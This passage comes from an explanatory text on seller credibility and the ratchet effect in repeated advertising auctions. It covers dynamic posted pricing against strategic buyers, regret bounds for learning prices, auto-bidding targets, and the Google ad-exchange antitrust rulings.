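This deviation does not violate the original definition of credibility, because the first bidder knows that the seller is breaking the rules. Banchio and colleagues therefore call an auction strongly credible if it is credible and no secret deal can benefit both the seller and one bidder. The optimal ascending auction is strongly credible, because the other bidders' best strategies don't depend on what the seller has arranged. The definition covers only deals with a single bidder, made before the seller has heard from anyone. A bidder approached later might refuse because he would have to consider what she had learned from the others. He might also refuse an early deal if he expected to buy from her again, since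 she would have shown him that she breaks her own rules.

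## Advertising auctions repeated with the same bidders

An advertising exchange sells to the same bidders again moments later, so it can profit from what it learns in one auction by openly setting a new reserve price for the next. Unlike a seller who cheats within a sale, it doesn't have to avoid detection.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a typical ad exchange. When someone opens a web page, the exchange sends a description of the page and the visitor, along with a reserve price, to computers that bid on advertisers' behalf. It then runs a second-price auction, and the winner shows an ad. Each showing of an ad is called an impression, and a single advertiser may want thousands a day. Because advertisers target narrow groups of people, many auctions attract only one bidder, who pays the reserve if it wins.

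Suppose an advertiser with no rivals values each day's batch of impressions at $10 for ten days. Today's reserve is $5. For the next nine days, the exchange sets the reserve at 90 percent of his bid today, and he buys at that price.

| Today's bid | Gain today | Later reserve | Gain over ten days | Exchange's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $9.00 | $14.00 | $86.00 |
| $5 | $5 | $4.50 | $54.50 | $45.50 |
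| $3 | $0 | $2.70 | $65.70 | $24.30 |

In a single second-price auction, the bidder could safely bid his value. Here, bidding his value earns him $40.50 less than bidding $5. If he is patient, he does even better by bidding $3 and missing today's impressions, but if a dollar tomorrow is worth 70 cents to him today, he prefers to bid $5. This is the ratchet effect again, and the exchange's naive rule makes it severe. A better rule would account for how bidders respond to it.

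### A new price every day

Devanur and colleagues study a seller who posts a price each day for a new unit of the same good. The buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and never changes, and neither side discounts. A seller who can fully commit charges 1/2 every day and earns n/4 over n days.

With two days and no commitment, the seller charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, she charges 0.3 again if the buyer refused and 0.6 if he bought. A buyer with value 0.6 gains 0.3 in total whether or not he buys on the first day, so everyone with a higher value buys that day. The seller's revenue is 0.45, which is 90 percent of the benchmark.

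The seller does much worse with more days. As in the ten-period rental example, a seller facing finitely many possible values charges the lowest one on all but the last few days. When values can be close to zero, as in the uniform case, her total revenue stays below a fixed amount however long the game lasts, so her share of the benchmark falls towards zero.

Devanur and colleagues also show that with three or more days, no equilibrium exists in which the buyer follows a simple cutoff each day. In the three-day case, a buyer exactly at the first day's cutoff would gain only once by accepting, since every later price would be at least his value. If he refused, he could buy at a profit on both remaining days.

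If the seller can promise not to raise the price after a purchase, but may still lower it, an equilibrium with simple cutoffs exists and total revenue grows roughly like √(n/2). Phone and internet companies make this kind of promise in one- and two-year contracts. The following figures come from Devanur and colleagues' exact recursion.

| Days | Full commitment | Promise not to raise the price | Share of benchmark |
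|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 100 | 25.00 | 6.18 | 25% |
| 365 | 91.25 | 12.57 | 14% |

With two days, the promise makes no difference, because the same buyers end up with the same number of units. With a hundred days, it helps the seller a great deal, but she still loses three quarters of the benchmark. Under the promise, a buyer keeps the price of his first purchase for all the remaining days, so that purchase resembles buying a durable good. This removes the ratchet effect but leaves the seller with Coase's problem. She opens at about 0.12, and even then only buyers with values above 0.93 accept, because the others expect her to lower the price.

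If the game has no last day and both sides discount the future, it matches the sale of a durable good exactly, so the stationary and reputational equilibria both carry over. Devanur and colleagues also require the seller to always charge the same fraction of the highest value the buyer may still have. As δ approaches 1, she then opens at a price of 0.586 and earns about 69 percent of the benchmark. The restriction helps because it stops her from speeding up her price cuts later, but it is hard to see who would enforce it.

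A seller may also do better if she cannot tailor her price to one buyer. Devanur and colleagues cite a result by Immorlica and others that when several buyers all face one posted price, the seller earns a constant fraction of the benchmark in one equilibrium.

### Buyers who do not look ahead

Advertisers range from small shops to companies with their own bidding software, and some probably ignore how today's bid affects tomorrow's reserve price. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, add such naive buyers, who buy whenever the price is at most their value. The seller cannot tell them from strategic buyers and cannot commit to future prices.

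With two periods, a few naive buyers lower the seller's revenue. A naive buyer refuses only if his value is below the price, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a low value and leads to a deeper price cut. Strategic buyers then have more reason to refuse. For uniform values and no discounting, the seller aims her prices at strategic buyers as long as they make up more than about 63 percent of the population. Below that share, she aims at naive buyers and earns more.

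The conclusion is more favorable to the seller over an unlimited horizon. There is an equilibrium in which she gives the good away every day if all buyers are strategic, their values can be as low as zero and δ is at least 1/2. Patel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears once some buyers are naive. In a family of other equilibria, she earns at least a constant fraction of the benchmark if δ is not too close to 1, however few naive buyers there are. These equilibria also exist without naive buyers, so the result is partly an argument about which equilibrium to expect.

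### Learning a price from someone who knows you are learning

An exchange may not know how bidders' values are distributed. It can experiment with prices, and computer scientists have long had algorithms that find the best price when buyers respond honestly. Amin and colleagues point out that these algorithms fail against a strategic buyer. If he accepts only very low prices, the algorithm correctly learns that high prices earn nothing and offers him low prices.

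*Strategic regret* is the difference between what the seller earns and what she would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. For a buyer with an unchanging value v and T impressions, that benchmark is vT. The seller can commit to a pricing rule, since she announces her algorithm in advance and keeps to it, but she doesn't know the buyer's value.

Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a small percentage whenever the buyer refuses. Let B be the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights 1 + δ + δ² + … that he gives to successive impressions, which is about 1/(1 − δ). The seller herself does not discount. With the best step size, her regret is at most

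√T × (4vB + 2v ln(1/v)) + v,

or of order B√T. Dividing by T shows that the loss per impression goes to zero if B grows more slowly than √T.

Small steps make refusing unattractive. With a million impressions, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1 percent. The buyer loses today's gain and saves 0.1 percent on each later purchase, so with B = 10 he starts buying once the price is about 1 percent below his value. For v = 0.5, a slightly sharper form of the bound gives these limits on the seller's loss:

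| Buyer's δ per impression | B | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% |

Amin and colleagues justify the assumption that buyers are impatient by noting that an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release, and that advertisers want to reach people soon after they have looked at a product. But the discount factor δ in the table applies to each impression, so an advertiser who bids on a thousand impressions a day with a δ of 0.999 would value tomorrow's impressions at only 37 percent of today's. If he valued them at 99 percent, B would be about 100,000 and this guarantee would be useless.

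The seller still needs the buyer to be somewhat impatient, because Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least B/12 for some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, B equals T, and the seller loses at least a fixed share of her target however many auctions she runs. The proof uses a lottery over impressions, like Baron and Besanko's lottery over periods, to show that the seller faces the same limit as in a single sale, where no mechanism can extract nearly the full value from every type.

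If the buyer is less patient than the seller, the seller can earn more than the commitment benchmark used so far, which assumes that both discount equally. The seller can give up revenue early, when the buyer cares most, and recover it later. If values are uniform on [0,1], a seller who learns v while giving up little revenue earns about 1/2 per impression on average, while Myerson's price earns 1/4.

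When the buyer's value changes from one impression to the next, the seller has to learn the distribution of values. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm tries each price for a while and then uses the best one for longer. It experiments more than statistical accuracy alone would require, so that a buyer who wants to mislead it has to give up a larger number of profitable purchases.

### The bounds in 2025 and 2026

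Later work on a buyer with a fixed value has reduced how fast regret grows with T. The rule in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) never lowers its price, and its regret grows only like log log T, where log log T is about 2.6 for a million impressions and 3.0 for a billion. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) compares the main bounds, including results by Drutsa and by Haghtalab and colleagues.

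| Selling rule | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| Posted prices, Amin and colleagues (2013) | B√T |
| Posted prices, Drutsa (2017) | B log B × log log T |
| Posted prices, Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) | log T + B log B |
| Two-item menus, Zuo (2026) | B |
| Lower limit for any menu | B |

Zuo's rule removes T by offering two options. Suppose the seller knows that v is between 0.4 and 0.6. She offers the good for certain at 0.42, or an 80 percent chance of it for a payment of 0.32. A buyer with value 0.55 prefers the first option, which gains him 0.13 rather than 0.12, while one with value 0.45 prefers the second, which gains him 0.04 rather than 0.03. The seller learns from the choice which half of the range to search next, and she sells the good with at least 80 percent probability either way. With a posted price, she would have to risk a refusal to learn as much.

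To discourage lying, the seller repeats the same menu many times and requires the buyer to choose the same option each time. If he switches, she never sells to him again. A buyer who wants to appear weak must accept the worse option for a long time before he benefits.

No posted-price rule can avoid the log log T term, so menus are strictly better in theory. The practical improvement is probably modest, because log log T grows slowly and the bounds leave out constant factors. Zuo's seller also needs considerable commitment, because once a buyer has switched, she would rather resume selling to him than carry out her threat.

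With several buyers, the seller can limit what any one bid reveals. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025), the seller privately selects which bids to learn from, so lowering a particular bid seldom affects later prices. The paper also proves that finding good prices in its model is computationally hard even when every buyer is honest.

### Letting the platform bid

Many advertisers no longer choose individual bids. Instead, an advertiser can give the platform a goal, which software turns into a bid for each auction (*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, 2024). If the goal is a target cost per acquisition, the software gets as many sales or sign-ups as it can while keeping their average cost at or below the target.

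This seems a poor choice for an advertiser who wants profit, since the last few sales may cost more than they are worth. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, both at Google, offer an explanation based on distrust. Their model has four stages:

1. The platform announces a second-price auction and a reserve.
2. The advertiser submits either an ordinary bid, the most he will pay for any one sale, or a target for the average cost.
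3. The platform sees his choice and may change the reserve.
4. The software bids, and the auctions take place.

The platform does not know the advertiser's value, and does not need to once it has his bid. In the simplest version, he has no rivals, but publishers set minimum prices for their ad space. Suppose he values each sale at $10, and there is enough space for 100 sales, with minimum prices spread evenly from $0 to $10 per sale.

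If he submits an ordinary bid, the platform raises the reserve to match it, so he pays his bid for everything he buys. His best bid is $5. He gets 50 sales, pays $250 and makes a profit of $250.

If the advertiser instead sets a target of $5 per sale, the platform can get no more than $5 per sale on average, so it earns most by selling as much as possible. With no reserve, the software can buy all 100 sales at their minimum prices, which average exactly $5. The platform receives $500, and the advertiser's profit is also $500. A reserve of $3 would raise the price of the cheap space, so the software could buy less of the expensive space without exceeding the target. Sales would fall to 90 and the platform's revenue to $450. The platform has no reason to add a reserve, so its announcement of a zero reserve is credible.

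If the advertiser's value is uniform between $0 and $10, the platform earns $208 on average with full commitment. Without it, the platform earns $167 with targets (20 percent less) and $83 with ordinary bids (60 percent less).

Mehta and Perlroth prove that the advertiser prefers the target for any smooth distribution of minimum prices. The platform also earns more from targets if expensive space is plentiful enough, as it is here. Mehta and Perlroth state that the platform's advantage can be arbitrarily large, but the example in their March 2023 text contains an algebra error. With the correct bid, the platform in that example earns at most about 2.7 times as much from targets as from ordinary bids. When expensive space is scarce, the platform can earn more from ordinary bids. In one of their examples, an advertiser with a value of 100 pays 9 in total with an ordinary bid and 4.6 with a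 target.

The advertiser has the same preference when he faces rivals, provided that they never bid above their values and the platform can set a separate reserve for each bidder and each piece of ad space. Suppose he would have bid $5 and paid $5 per sale. If he sets a target of $5 instead, the platform could reproduce that outcome with a reserve of $5. It will choose different reserves only if they earn more, and Mehta and Perlroth show that the extra revenue cannot come at his expense. They do not solve for the equilibrium or the platform's revenue in this case.

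The argument depends only on what the advertiser believes, so even an honest platform may gain by offering targets to advertisers who distrust it. But advertisers may also choose targets because they are easier to use or because their managers care about sales volume, and the model cannot distinguish these motives from distrust. Mehta and Perlroth also note that audits and repeated dealings can make a platform's rules more trustworthy.

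Repeated dealings could also weaken the protection a target gives. In the example, a target of $5 reveals a value of $10, but the platform has no use for that information in a single round. If the platform could use it next month, the advertiser would have a reason to set a lower target now.

*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for algorithms that bidders in repeated auctions can use to learn from experience without letting the auctioneer exploit how they learn.

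### What is known about Google's exchange

Google owns the ad exchange AdX, the ad server DFP, through which publishers offer their space, and AdWords, a tool advertisers use to buy it. The accusation closest to the theory comes from a lawsuit that Texas and other states filed in December 2020. The states allege that Google secretly used bidders' past bids to set individual reserve prices in what bidders believed was an ordinary second-price auction. They also allege that a secret program called Bernanke used past bids to adjust the offers AdWords sent to AdX. Google denies wrongdoing. It has acknowledged that Bernanke existed and says that other companies' buying tools use comparable data.

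Google sells search advertising through separate auctions. A Google executive testified in 2023 that the company tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes, and in August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had adjusted its auctions to raise the price of text ads. Google argued that the higher prices reflected better ads.

In 2019, Google moved its ad exchange from second-price to first-price auctions, saying this would make the market simpler and more transparent. The change fits Akbarpour and Li's result that first-price auctions are credible, but it does not show that Google had been overcharging anyone. It also does not solve the commitment problem in repeated auctions, because an exchange can still base tomorrow's reserve on today's bids.

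In the main ruling on the exchange, a competition case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found on April 17, 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display ads on the open web, and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX (EconoTimes, *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*). *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, by Montoya (2026), a critic of the later remedies, lists some of the policies involved. Under "Last Look", AdX could see the best competing price before it bid. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher reserve for AdX than for other exchanges.

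These findings concern harm to publishers and rival exchanges, and they do not establish that Google secretly changed reserves after seeing bids. After the ruling, Google said it disagreed with the decision about its publisher tools and would appeal. It argued that publishers have many options and choose its products because they are simple, affordable and effective.

In September 2026, Brinkema declined to order the sale of AdX. According to Montoya, Google must instead let DFP work with other exchanges on the same terms as with AdX, and AdWords may not favor Google's own exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. The order lasts six years, with a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also does not have to open DFP's auction code to the public. Publishing the code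 could have helped outsiders check how the auctions work, so they will depend more on the monitor.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission believes only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct. The US Justice Department welcomed the ordered changes but did not rule out appealing the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.
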